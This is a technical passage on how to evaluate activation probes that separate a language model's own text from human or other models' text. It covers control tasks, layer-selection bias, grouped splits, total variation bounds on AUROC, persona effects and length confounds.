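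They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on parts of speech but 92.8% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. Its high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore much weaker evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy on parts of speech. Dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, did not reliably help.

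Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from easier access to each word's identity.

A control task for a self-versus-other probe needs a repeated property other than the text itself, because whole texts rarely recur the way words do. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to AUROC. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning can restore a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early positions do so more often, so the paper uses two controls for position. The first gives all states at a position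 the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. The second shuffles the real labels within each position. The probes' AUROCs exceeded the second control's by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone did not explain their success. In a self-versus-other dataset, the repeated property could be the prompt.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises an objection to selectivity. Its method, which probes a model by prompting it, reached 74.48% on a control task with random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That small gap made it the least selective method in the study, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that accuracy on random labels doesn't necessarily come from the probe alone. If the activations already encode the identity of each word, a high control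 score partly reflects that information. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution about a probe's result, but it doesn't prove that the probe got that result by memorising.

### Reporting the best layer

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the highest AUROC, which can be well above 0.5 even if no layer separates the two classes. With 50 test texts per class and no separation, a layer's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.058. If the model has 32 layers whose scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest is on average 2.07 standard deviations above 0.5, or about 0.62. The chance that at least one layer passes a one-sided 5% significance test is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%.

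Neighbouring layers of a real model hold much the same information, so their probes make similar errors and their AUROCs are not independent. If the AUROCs of every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.8, the expected best AUROC would fall to about 0.55. Using more texts also lowers it, to 0.54 for 32 independent layers with 500 texts per class.

Replacing every test AUROC A below 0.5 with 1 − A adds to this bias. With 50 texts per class and no separation, the expected AUROC after this replacement is about 0.55 for a single probe and 0.64 for the best of 32 independent layers. Often nothing in the training data justifies the reversal. *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* reports test scores below 0.5 from classifiers that scored well above 0.5 on their training data. Nobody could have known to reverse those predictions before seeing the outcomes, so the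 study treats the low scores as an absence of skill.

To keep the choice of layer from inflating the AUROC, a researcher can split the texts into three parts, fit probes on the first, choose the layer and direction on the second, and compute the reported AUROC on the third. When there are few texts, the researcher can instead use nested cross-validation, which repeats the choice within each training fold. Other options are to fix the layer in advance, or to compare the best layer's AUROC with the best layer's AUROC from each run with shuffled labels.

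Choosing among prompts can cause selection bias, just as choosing among layers can. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an attempt to improve the prompts of a model that checks clinical notes. Over 30 rounds, the procedure tested new prompts on 20 consultations and accepted 15 of them. The selected prompts seemed five to seven percentage points better on those 20. On 47 other consultations, the changes for the two judges were −2.3 and +0.4 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

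### Keeping related texts on one side of the split

A random split by text can leave related texts in both the training and test sets. If a model writes ten summaries of one article, they will share names, facts and often whole phrases. If eight are in the training set and two are in the test set, the probe can score the two highly because they resemble the eight, which raises the AUROC even if the probe has learned nothing that applies to a new article.

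Splitting paired texts between the training and test sets can also lower the AUROC. Researchers often pair each of the model's own texts with another text on the same topic, so that the probe can't use topic to identify the source. If one text is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the probe may learn to associate the topic with the first text's label. The second text has the same topic but the opposite label, so the probe tends to get it wrong.

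*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports that leakage between training and test sets both raised and lowered accuracy in an earlier version of the work, in which probes predicted which of two replies people preferred. One probe used the difference between the two replies' activations, and the dataset contained each difference twice, once with its sign reversed. The test set therefore included sign-reversed copies of training examples. Accuracy was 84.5%, and it fell to about 60% when both copies were kept on the same side of the split. A second probe saw one reply at a time, and 74% of its test replies had their partner in the training set. Its accuracy was 21.75%, far below chance, but rose above chance when the data was split by pair. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* found the same downward effect on a set of paired questions, where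 accuracy at one layer was 0.244 under a random split and 0.56 when pairs stayed together. Scores from a split that separates pairs are also no use for choosing a layer.

A grouped split prevents both leaks by keeping everything from one prompt or source document on the same side of the split. Laubrock, for instance, held out each human original together with all the AI texts derived from it. The group must be the largest unit the texts share. Two pairs of clinical notes from one consultation share a transcript, so *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* recommends splitting by consultation rather than by pair.

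Below-chance scores can also come from cross-validation itself, even when no texts are related. Removing one own text from a balanced set leaves slightly more other texts than own texts for training. A probe that favours the majority class will then give the held-out own text a lower score, and will likewise give a held-out other text a higher one. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024), a dummy predictor that returned only the negative of the average training label had an AUROC of 1.00 on random labels when one case was left out at a time, and still averaged 0.55 when 100 were left out. Holding out whole matched pairs avoids this problem by keeping the training classes equal in size.

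Pooling scores from all folds causes a related problem, because it compares scores from different probes, each with its own offset. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) reports that this biases AUROC downwards. Averaging the AUROCs computed within each fold removes that bias, but the average varies more on small datasets.

An ordinary shuffle of the labels can miss leakage between related texts. If an article has ten summaries, for example, the shuffle gives them a mixture of labels, so their resemblance no longer helps the probe. The shuffled AUROC then averages about 0.5 even though leakage has inflated the real one. A better shuffle picks one label at random for all of the model's own texts from a prompt and gives the other texts from that prompt the opposite label, so the probe can still use the resemblance. If the probe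 then scores reliably above 0.5 on the test set, related texts are in both the training and test sets. A simpler check is to count the prompts or documents that appear in both sets, which should be zero.

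## Which texts count as "other"

An AUROC reliably above 0.5 shows that a probe separates a model's own text from the other texts in one dataset. If people wrote all the other texts, the probe may have learned only how machine writing differs from human writing. It could then have an AUROC close to 1 and still be unable to tell the model's text from any other model's.

### Probes trained against human text

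The experiment by Ardoin and colleagues is a good test of this possibility, because they also tried their probes on text by other models. Their main experiment compared each model's short summaries of BBC articles only with human-written ones. These are the AUROCs on held-out texts:

| Model | With the article in the prompt | Summary alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.0000 | 0.9999 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9999 | 0.9916 |
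| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.9996 | 0.9903 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.9982 | 0.9858 |

The choice of layer made little difference. Above the lowest layer, the AUROC varied within a model by at most 0.006 with the article and 0.012 without it, so picking the best layer can't have inflated these results much. Even the lowest layer was never more than 0.024 below the best. At that depth, a model has combined little information across tokens, so an average over tokens mostly reflects which words the text contains. Vocabulary alone may therefore account for most of the separation, although controlling for length and topic barely changed the results.

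The transfer test helps show whether the probes learned to recognise one model's writing or machine writing in general. Ardoin and his co-authors kept each model's activations and classifier fixed and replaced that model's summaries with another model's. They counted the classifier as correct when it gave the other model's summary the label it had learned for its own model's text. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the classifier's own model on the diagonal.

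| Classifier and activations from | Ministral 3 8B text | Llama 3.1 8B text | Llama 3.2 3B text | Llama 3.2 1B text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.9 | 80.9 | 80.7 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 93.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.6 | 96.5 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 98.1 | 94.9 | 95.1 | 97.7 |

All three Llama classifiers were slightly more accurate on Ministral's summaries than on their own model's. If they had learned to recognise their own model's summaries, they would have labelled Ministral's "other" and classified only the human-written half of the test set correctly, for an accuracy of about 50%.

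The table also gives a rough AUROC for separating a model's own text from another model's, which is the comparison that the word "self" suggests. The human texts are the same within a row, so any difference in accuracy comes from the machine texts. If half the test texts are human, a one-point difference in accuracy means a two-point difference in how often the classifier gives the "own" label. The AUROC for yes-or-no answers is (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2, so here it equals 0.5 plus the difference in accuracy. For the Llama 3.1 8B classifier, the AUROC is 0.49 against Ministral's text, 0.52 against Llama 3.2 3B's and 0.54 against Llama 3.2 1B's. It might be somewhat higher if computed from the graded scores behind the labels.

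The Ministral classifier, by contrast, has AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73 against the three Llama models by the same calculation, so it detects something that is less common in Llama text. But it still labelled about 62% of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries and 54% of Llama 3.2 1B's as Ministral's. Ministral also wrote the longest summaries of the four models, and the classifier may have learned to treat short summaries as human.

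Ardoin and colleagues conclude that the activations capture model-specific traces which related models partly share. The Llama results don't fit this well, since the Llama classifiers transferred better to text from Ministral, an unrelated model, than to other Llama text. A simpler explanation is that they learned to separate machine text from human text, and that Ministral's summaries were especially easy to recognise as machine-written.

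The activations may still contain information about which model wrote a text. The classifiers never had to distinguish two models during training, so they did not need to use that information. Testing for it would require a new probe with other models' text in the negative class.

### Changing the model that reads

Another check is to keep the same texts but change the reader, the model whose activations the probe uses. If a probe on a model that wrote none of the texts separates them equally well, the probe's success doesn't depend on the reader being the author. The transfer table can't show whether this is the case, because each row changes both the reader and the texts the classifier was fitted to.

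Earlier research on detecting AI text used likelihoods instead of activations. *Smaller Language Models are Better Zero-shot Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues, 2024) measured how much small edits lowered a text's likelihood under one model. Machine text tends to lose more likelihood than human text. When computed with OPT-125M, a very small open model, this measure separated GPT-4's text from human text with an AUROC of 0.90.

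Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RepreGuard*, did the same with activations. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on paper abstracts, news, stories and reviews written by humans or by ChatGPT, Claude Instant, Google's PaLM and Llama 2 70B. For each of 512 training pairs, they subtracted the human text's activations from the machine text's, then found the main direction of these differences at every layer. They scored each text by its average position along these directions, over all tokens and layers. The average AUROC was 0.949 on 1,000 test pairs per generating model, including tests on models absent from the training pairs.

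They then tried 18 readers, none of which had written any of the texts. Llama 3.1 8B did best, averaging 0.947 on this smaller test, but Phi-2, with a third as many parameters, reached 0.941. Fifteen others scored between 0.77 and 0.94. Only GPT-Neo 2.7B, at 0.497, failed to separate the texts.

The RepreGuard figures probably understate how well the scores rank the texts. Binoculars, one of the detectors in the comparison, needs no training, so the choice of training texts can't change how it ranks the test texts. Yet its reported AUROC on ChatGPT's text ranges from 0.924 to 0.986 depending on that choice, probably because the researchers set a threshold on the training texts and computed AUROC from the resulting yes-or-no labels.

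Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) later found even stronger separation in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*. They trained a logistic regression at each layer of Llama 3 8B and averaged the layers' scores. The AUROC for separating human text from model text was 0.971 for a Cohere model, 0.993 for GPT-4, 0.995 for a Llama model and 0.993 for a Mistral model. When they trained on text from one of these four models and tested on text from another, the average AUROCs were still between 0.927 and 0.991. The probe needed at most about a hundred labelled examples to come close to its best performance.

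Quaremba and colleagues also ran RepreGuard on three benchmarks other than the one in its main tests, and its AUROC there was only 0.50 to 0.89. That comparison may be unfair to RepreGuard, since all of its values are multiples of 0.002, as yes-or-no labels on 250 texts per class would produce. The success of their own probes across authors is better evidence. They found that probes trained on different datasets pointed in similar directions, and that human texts scored closer to machine text the more heavily an AI had edited them. They call this property "machineness", but caution that other features of the datasets could be responsible and that they haven't shown the direction to be universal.

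A high AUROC on a model's own activations is therefore not enough to show self-recognition. The probe should also separate the model's text from other text better than a probe trained the same way on another model's activations for the same texts. Such an advantage is plausible, because some models show one on the likelihood measure. In the tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues, OPT-6.7B separated its own text from human text with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4's text and 0.33 for OPT-125M's. Authorship is not the only factor, however. OPT-125M reached 1.00 on its own text and 0.90 on OPT-6.7B's, and the researchers found that small models were generally better at separating machine text from human text, whichever model wrote it.

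### How different the texts are

No reader can separate two sources whose texts are alike. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the sources differ. For any set of possible texts, such as all those that begin with "The", each source has some probability of producing a text in that set. TV is the largest difference between the two sources' probabilities over all possible sets. It is 0 if each text has the same probability under both sources, and 1 if the sources never produce the same text.

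Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

The proof starts from the fact that the texts scoring above any given threshold form a set, so the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. This means the ROC curve cannot rise above the line "false positive rate + TV". The part of the unit square above that line is a triangle in the top left corner, with two short sides of length 1 − TV. Its area is (1 − TV)²/2, and subtracting that from 1 gives the formula.

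With a TV of 0.1, the AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595. Sadasivan and his co-authors were writing about human and machine text, but the result holds for any two sources, including two models. It also applies to probes, because a model computes its activations from the text, and they can't contain more information about the source than the text does.

The best possible detector reaches this ceiling only for some pairs of sources. It can always do at least as well as a yes-or-no answer based on the set with the largest gap, which has an AUROC of ½ + TV/2. The best achievable AUROC lies between these two values:

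| TV | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.595 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.755 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.995 |

Two copies of a model with the same prompts and sampling settings produce text distributions with a total variation distance (TV) of 0, so no probe can separate their texts better than chance. If one copy is then trained a little further, the TV will usually be small, and the maximum possible AUROC will stay close to 0.5. An AUROC of 0.55 against text from the further-trained copy might be close to that maximum, while the same AUROC against human text would probably be far below the maximum for that comparison.

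Researchers can't calculate TV directly for real text because there are far too many possible texts. But they can rearrange the formula to get a lower bound, since an AUROC of A requires a TV of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)). Llama 3.1 8B's probe scored an AUROC of 0.9916 on summaries alone, so TV there is at least 0.87, ignoring sampling error. A low AUROC doesn't show that TV is low, because the probe may be poor. If another classifier separates the same texts well, the ceiling that TV sets on AUROC didn't cause the low score.

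Sadasivan and colleagues argued from their result that detection will get harder as models imitate people more closely. Their evidence came only from small artificial languages and GPT-2. They merged GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups of tokens so that they could estimate TV, and found that larger versions had a smaller TV from the web text. The argument doesn't yet apply to the BBC summaries, where even Llama 3.2 1B, the hardest of the four models to detect, must have a TV of at least 0.83 from the human writers. The ceiling matters more for comparisons between models.

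Giving the probe the prompt as well as the text can raise the ceiling on its AUROC. Suppose one model calls a storm "severe" and another calls it "violent", but they do the reverse with crimes. If the two words are equally common in both models' summaries overall, the word alone doesn't help identify the author, but it does when combined with the article. When both sources respond to the same prompts, the TV with the prompt is the average of the TVs for each prompt, which is never below the TV for the texts alone. This fits the slightly higher AUROCs in the first column of the BBC results, although the prompt also changes the activations themselves.

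### Why longer samples help

The total variation distance (TV) between two models' outputs can be small for single sentences but large for long texts. Suppose one model uses some construction in 55% of its sentences, another uses it in 45%, and they don't differ otherwise. The TV for one sentence is 0.1, and checking for the construction gives an AUROC of 0.55. In longer texts, a probe can count the sentences that use the construction. If sentences are independent, the AUROC of that count is roughly 0.76 for 25 sentences, 0.92 for 100 and above 0.99 for 400.

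*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument in general form, in reply to Sadasivan and colleagues. If two sources differ at all, the TV between collections of n independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows, and the ceiling on AUROC rises with it. The number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance between single samples, so halving that distance requires about four times as many samples. Chakraborty and colleagues had in mind cases such as a social media account, where an investigator can examine many posts at once.

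Sentences within one text aren't independent, because they share a topic and a writer who has used a phrase once is more likely to use it again. Each extra sentence so adds less information than the formula for independent samples implies. Extra text still can't lower the highest achievable AUROC, because the best detector could ignore it. Chen, Wu and colleagues found that RepreGuard's AUROC rose from 0.842 on 64-token texts to 0.929 on 256-token texts.

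An AUROC for short summaries is therefore hard to compare with one for long essays. In the example above, the same two models with the same difference in style would give an AUROC of 0.76 on 25-sentence texts and 0.92 on 100-sentence texts.

### What a pooled AUROC hides

Some studies do include other models' text, but combine it with human text into one negative class. As noted earlier, the resulting AUROC is an average over the sources, weighted by their shares. To see why, let πₖ be the share of the other texts that comes from source k, and let S and T be the scores of a random own text and a random other text. Then

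P(S > T) = π₁ P(S > T₁) + π₂ P(S > T₂) + …

where Tₖ is the score of a random text from source k. Ties split in the same way.

A probe might have an AUROC of 0.99 against human texts and 0.55 against texts from a sibling model. If 90% of the other texts are human and 10% are the sibling's, the pooled AUROC is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.946. The probe barely distinguishes the model's writing from the sibling's, but a reader might take the pooled figure as strong evidence that it recognises the model's own writing.

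We can't calculate the AUROC for each source from the pooled figure without the individual scores. If the pooled AUROC is 0.946 and a tenth of the other texts came from the sibling, the AUROC against the sibling could be anything from 0.46 to 1. Researchers should report one AUROC per source, and they need enough texts from each. With 500 of the model's own texts and 500 other texts, 50 of them from the sibling, the standard error of the sibling comparison is about 0.043 if the probe doesn't separate the two at all. An AUROC of 0.55 would be only a little more than one standard error above chance.

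The proportions also matter during training. When the negative class is mostly human text, a probe can reduce its errors most by separating machine text from human text, and may miss a weaker difference between two models. The averaging formula applies only to a fixed probe, and a new probe trained only on the model's own text and the sibling's text might score well above 0.55 on that comparison.

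The AUROC is also an average when the positive class mixes text from several models. After training on ChatGPT's text, RepreGuard had an AUROC of 0.998 on ChatGPT and 0.996 on Llama 2 70B, but 0.887 on PaLM and 0.850 on Claude Instant. The average, 0.933, is more than 0.04 away from each of the four.

### What "self" covers

Text from related models could count as self or as other, and the choice changes what the AUROC measures. Related models include different sizes in one family, and base and instruct versions of the same model. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruct version, trained further as an assistant. Under the definition used here, a base version's text counts as other for the instruct version.

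A second experiment by Ardoin and colleagues shows that a signature in a text can be partly readable across versions of a model. They added one of two random vectors to a model's activations while it wrote, then trained a small neural network to tell from the finished text which vector they had used. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as both writer and reader, the network reached an F1 of 0.99 on answers to general questions. F1 fell to 0.85 when the base version wrote the answers and the instruct version read them, and to 0.51, about chance, when Ministral was the writer. The researchers added this signature artificially, so a model's natural style may not carry across models in the same way.

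A model can write in very different voices without any change to its weights. A developer or user can assign it a persona, such as a pirate, through the system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct summarise 30 news articles in one sentence each under 22 personas. He then showed the model every summary, under each persona and with no persona prompt, and asked whether it had written the text. Without a persona prompt, the model responds as the Assistant, its default character from post-training. The result is a matrix of the probabilities that each of the 23 evaluators (the 22 personas and the Assistant) claimed the text of each of the 22 writers.

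The Assistant gave its own summaries an average probability of 0.85 to 0.88 of being its own, compared with 0.89 for the librarian's and 0.05 for the pirate's. If it answered yes with these probabilities, its answers would have an AUROC of about 0.91 for its own summaries against the pirate's, but only 0.49 against the librarian's. It also classified the base model's summaries as its own about as readily as those it had written, and rejected nearly all human ones. The Assistant treated text as its own if it could have written that text as the Assistant, even when another version of the model was the author.

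The rest of the matrix falls into two groups. The Assistant, librarian, professor, robot and several others mostly claimed each other's text, and the pirate, dragon, poet, wizard and other distinctive characters mostly claimed each other's. Claims between the groups were rare. Each persona claimed its own text at a higher rate than any other persona did, with an average of 0.78, so the judgements didn't depend only on the group. The judgements were also asymmetric. The pirate claimed the dragon's text with a probability of 0.97, but the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30.

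G. measured how far each persona prompt moved the model's average activations from those of the Assistant. The further it moved them, the less of that persona's text the Assistant claimed as its own (r = −0.88). The Assistant also claimed less of a persona's text when its next-token predictions on that text were more uncertain than the persona's own (r = −0.81). For evaluators such as the pirate and the dragon, the difference between the evaluator's uncertainty and the writer's did not predict which texts they claimed. Their claims depended more on whether they were less uncertain about a text than the Assistant would have been.

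G. suggests that a model playing a distinctive character compares "I wrote this" with "the Assistant wrote this", because the Assistant is the only alternative it can always represent. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model, with 30 summaries per cell. The matrix records the model's answers, so a probe trained on its activations might separate self from other differently.

A researcher building a self-versus-other dataset therefore has to specify the system prompt and sampling settings along with the model version. At temperatures of 2.5 and above, where sampling becomes very random, the Assistant stopped claiming even its own summaries. These choices can change the AUROC substantially. If we treat the Assistant's claim rate for human text as zero, its yes-or-no answers separate its default text from human text with an AUROC of about 0.94, and its pirate text from human text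 with about 0.53. A positive class split equally between the two would give 0.73, although the same model wrote all of it.

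## Length, format and topic

A probe can separate a model's own text from other text by detecting a confound, a property other than authorship that differs between the two classes. If a dataset contrasts a model's 300-word answers with people's 50-word answers, a probe can reach an AUROC near 1 by detecting length. Formatting and subject matter can be confounds too.

### How far length alone can go

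Suppose a classifier scores each text by its number of tokens. Its AUROC is the probability that a random own text is longer than a random other text. If the own lengths follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and the other lengths one with μ₂ and σ₂, the calculation is the same as for d′, except that the two standard deviations can differ:

AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)).

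Ardoin and colleagues report that their human-written BBC summaries averaged 25.7 tokens, with a standard deviation of 8.85. The last column below applies the formula to their figures. They did not report the values in that column.

| Model | Mean tokens | Standard deviation | AUROC from length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 44.0 | 9.97 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0 | 4.36 | 0.70 |
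| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8 | 4.20 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.1 | 6.23 | 0.55 |

A classifier can use length to separate the texts better than this, because the models' summaries also vary less in length than the human ones. Under the same assumptions, scoring each text by how close its length is to 33 tokens would separate Llama 3.1 8B's summaries from human ones with an AUROC of 0.76. For Llama 3.2 1B, the best target is about 28 tokens and the AUROC is 0.62. Real token counts are never exactly normal, so a researcher who has the texts should compute the AUROC directly from their lengths.

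All four probes scored above 0.98 on the summaries alone, so length can't explain all of their performance. If length and a probe's other cues are independent and normally distributed, their d′ values combine as the square root of the sum of squares, which gives an estimate of length's contribution. Llama 3.1 8B's probe had an AUROC of 0.9916, or a d′ of 3.38, and length alone has a d′ of 0.76. Removing length leaves √(3.38² − 0.76²) = 3.29, which is an AUROC of 0.990. The same calculation lowers Ministral's AUROC from 0.9999 to 0.9997.

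Length would matter much more for a weaker probe. A probe that made full use of length would need an AUROC of only 0.71 from its other cues to reach 0.93 on Ministral's summaries.

### How length enters the activations

A probe receives only activations, so it can use text length only if the activations encode it. For a probe on the last token, the length information probably comes from that token's position. The last token of a 44-token summary is at position 44, and its activation can depend on the 43 tokens before it, so that activation may differ from the activation of the same token at position 26.

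*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) offers some evidence for this from computer code. It measured how a model's neurons respond to different kinds of code statement, and added padding before the statements to move them later in the prompt. The readings for eight kinds of statement changed with the padding. Part of the change came from the method, which compared each reading with a reference for its part of the prompt. Using one reference throughout reduced the index of length sensitivity by a median of 26%, but six of the eight kinds remained sensitive. Padding changes the context as well as the position, so the test can't isolate the effect of position.

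Averaging over tokens might seem to remove length. Ardoin and colleagues describe their averaged vector as independent of a text's length, which is true of the number of entries in the vector but not necessarily of their values. In an average over n tokens, the first token has a weight of 1/n. If c is the first token's activation and m is the average of the others, then

r = m + (c − m) / n.

This dependence on n matters mainly because the first token's activation is enormous in many models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports values hundreds or thousands of times greater than those of other tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced such "massive activations" through Llama and Qwen models. They occur in only a few entries of the vector. Early layers create them, late layers cancel them, and in between they are nearly the same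 for every input.

A nearly constant spike would turn the average into a measure of length. Suppose one entry is 300 at the first token and about 0 everywhere else. Its average over a text of n tokens is about 300/n, which is 11.5 for 26 tokens and 6.8 for 44. Longer texts have lower averages, so a linear probe with a negative weight on this entry would rank texts by length and match the AUROCs in the table above. Ardoin and colleagues standardised each entry before fitting, which changes the entry's scale but not this ranking.

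This route is an inference. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Ardoin and colleagues tested whether a probe on averaged activations reads length from the first token, and two of the BBC results suggest that it wasn't the main source of the separation:

- The AUROCs were slightly higher with the article in the prompt, where the average covers the article's tokens too. The articles ran to as many as 2,048 characters, or perhaps 500 tokens. At that length, five extra tokens in the summary change 1/n by about 1%, far less than the differences between articles do.
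- Llama 3.1 8B's lowest layer still reached about 0.97 on the summaries alone. In Llama 2 7B, the spike first appears in the second layer. If Llama 3.1 8B is similar, its lowest layer has no spike to read.

Researchers can close off much of this route by leaving the first token out of the average. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* drops the opening special marker and whitespace-only tokens. That may not be enough for every model, since *House of Cards* (2024) notes that massive activations can also occur at delimiter tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found them on two tokens in Llama 2 7B, so researchers should check every position for outliers before averaging.

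### Length as evidence

A longer text gives a probe more evidence, even when the model's own texts and the other texts are equally long. In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) varied the length of texts generated by the model OLMo 3.1 32B and found that every detector they compared did worse on shorter texts.

The gain from longer text may come partly from context, not only from the number of tokens. Ardoin and colleagues added random vectors to a model's activations as it wrote. Their classifier was near chance on the earliest tokens of the finished text and much more accurate on later ones, whose activations draw on more of the text. The random vectors were an artificial signature, but a model's natural style could also become easier to detect later in a text.

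Length is a confound only when it differs between the classes. To separate this confound from the effect of having more text, a researcher can group own–other pairs of nearly equal length, for example about 25 tokens or about 100, and compute the AUROC for each group. Within a group, length doesn't indicate the source. If the AUROC is higher for the longer pairs, longer texts contain more evidence of their source, or at least differ more in some other respect. Truncating every text to 25 tokens would also remove the confound, but it would discard most of that evidence.

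### Making lengths equal

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for texts of the right length. Ardoin and colleagues gave their models a word range and told them to write one sentence where possible and never more than two. This worked well for Llama 3.2 1B but badly for Ministral, whose summaries were still 71% longer than the human ones. The instruction can also affect style, because a model may write differently when it has to compress an article.

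Another approach is to keep only pairs of similar length. In a stricter test, Ardoin and colleagues retained the 10% of pairs closest in length, which differed by less than 22 characters. They also converted every summary to lowercase and removed the punctuation. Accuracy barely changed:

| News subset | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.20 |
| Business | +0.31 |
| Entertainment | −0.41 |
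| Technology | −0.22 |
| UK | −0.24 |
| World | −0.47 |

This is good evidence that length, capitals and punctuation did not produce most of the separation, and it agrees with the calculation above. But the match was not exact. Twenty-two characters is around four or five tokens, nearly as much as the original average gap between Llama 3.1 8B and the human writers. Matching also discarded 90% of the pairs, and the rest may be unusual, for instance because they contain the model's shortest summaries or the humans' longest.

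Truncation keeps more of the data. Ackerman and Panickssery used it after noticing that Llama 3 8B Instruct's texts tended to be longer than the human ones in three of their four datasets. The median ratio of model to human length was 1.5 on two sets of news summaries, 1.4 on continuations of documents and forum posts, and 0.71 on DOLLY, a set of answers based on Wikipedia articles. When asked which of two texts it had written, the model tended to pick the longer one. They therefore trimmed all texts to a set number of characters, so that the model never had to compare a complete text with a cut-off one.

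After trimming, the model lost most or all of its ability to tell its own text from that of other models, except the Llama 3 base model, whose text is sometimes degenerate. It could still tell its own text from human text, though less accurately than before on most datasets. On DOLLY its accuracy against human text rose, presumably because picking the longer text as its own had been the wrong strategy there.

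Trimming removes evidence as well as the length cue, so it could have lowered accuracy for either reason. Ackerman and Panickssery also got similar results when they kept only texts that were already equally long, without trimming them, which suggests that accuracy fell mainly because the length cue was gone.

They also question whether length was a confound at all. The base model's texts were also longer than the human ones, but it was more likely to attribute longer texts to someone else, and trimming improved its accuracy on both sets of news summaries. The chat model correctly treated greater length as a sign of its own writing, perhaps because it had learned in post-training that its answers tend to be long. If so, length is part of what it has learned about its own writing. The evidence for this is weak, since a model that guessed whether its own texts were the longer or shorter ones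 would be right half the time. The question is different for a probe, which learns from the labels which class is longer, regardless of what the model has learned.

Truncation also leaves traces of the original length. The first 20 tokens of a 25-token summary have to cover most of the story, while the first 20 of a 44-token summary may only introduce it. If the limit is close to the usual length of one class's texts, more of those texts will end in a complete sentence. Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed by characters, so their texts could still differ in number of tokens, which determines a token's position and its weight in an average.

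### Short answers ranked the wrong way round

A model may not use a difference in length, or may use it incorrectly. Leinonen and Denny (2026), in *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic*, collected work from 913 students on an introductory programming course in Auckland. In one exercise, students wrote a sentence on which of two pieces of code, identical except for spacing, was easier to read. In another, they wrote a longer reflection on learning a new programming language. GPT-4o wrote 100 answers to each exercise under three prompts: a plain one, one with instructions to sound like a student, and one that added instructions to use typos and informal language. A prompted language model then estimated, ten times per answer, how likely a language model was to have written it.

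Leinonen and Denny report Cliff's δ, the share of pairs in which the student's answer got the higher estimate minus the share in which GPT-4o's did. The AUROC for GPT-4o's answers is therefore (1 − δ)/2. The table shows this next to the AUROC that length alone would give under the normal formula. That formula is only a rough guide here because the students' answers varied so much in length.

| Exercise | Prompt to GPT-4o | Students' mean length (characters) | GPT-4o's mean length (characters) | AUROC from length alone | AUROC of the estimates |
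|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Plain | 440 | 2,329 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Reflection | Student | 440 | 1,893 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Reflection | Student with typos | 440 | 1,578 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Short answer | Plain | 92 | 215 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Short answer | Student | 92 | 204 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Short answer | Student with typos | 92 | 306 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

On the short answers, all three AUROCs are below 0.5. The detector's yes-or-no verdicts showed the same pattern, labelling 67% of the students' answers as machine-written, but only 30% of GPT-4o's plain answers and 0.4% of those with typos.

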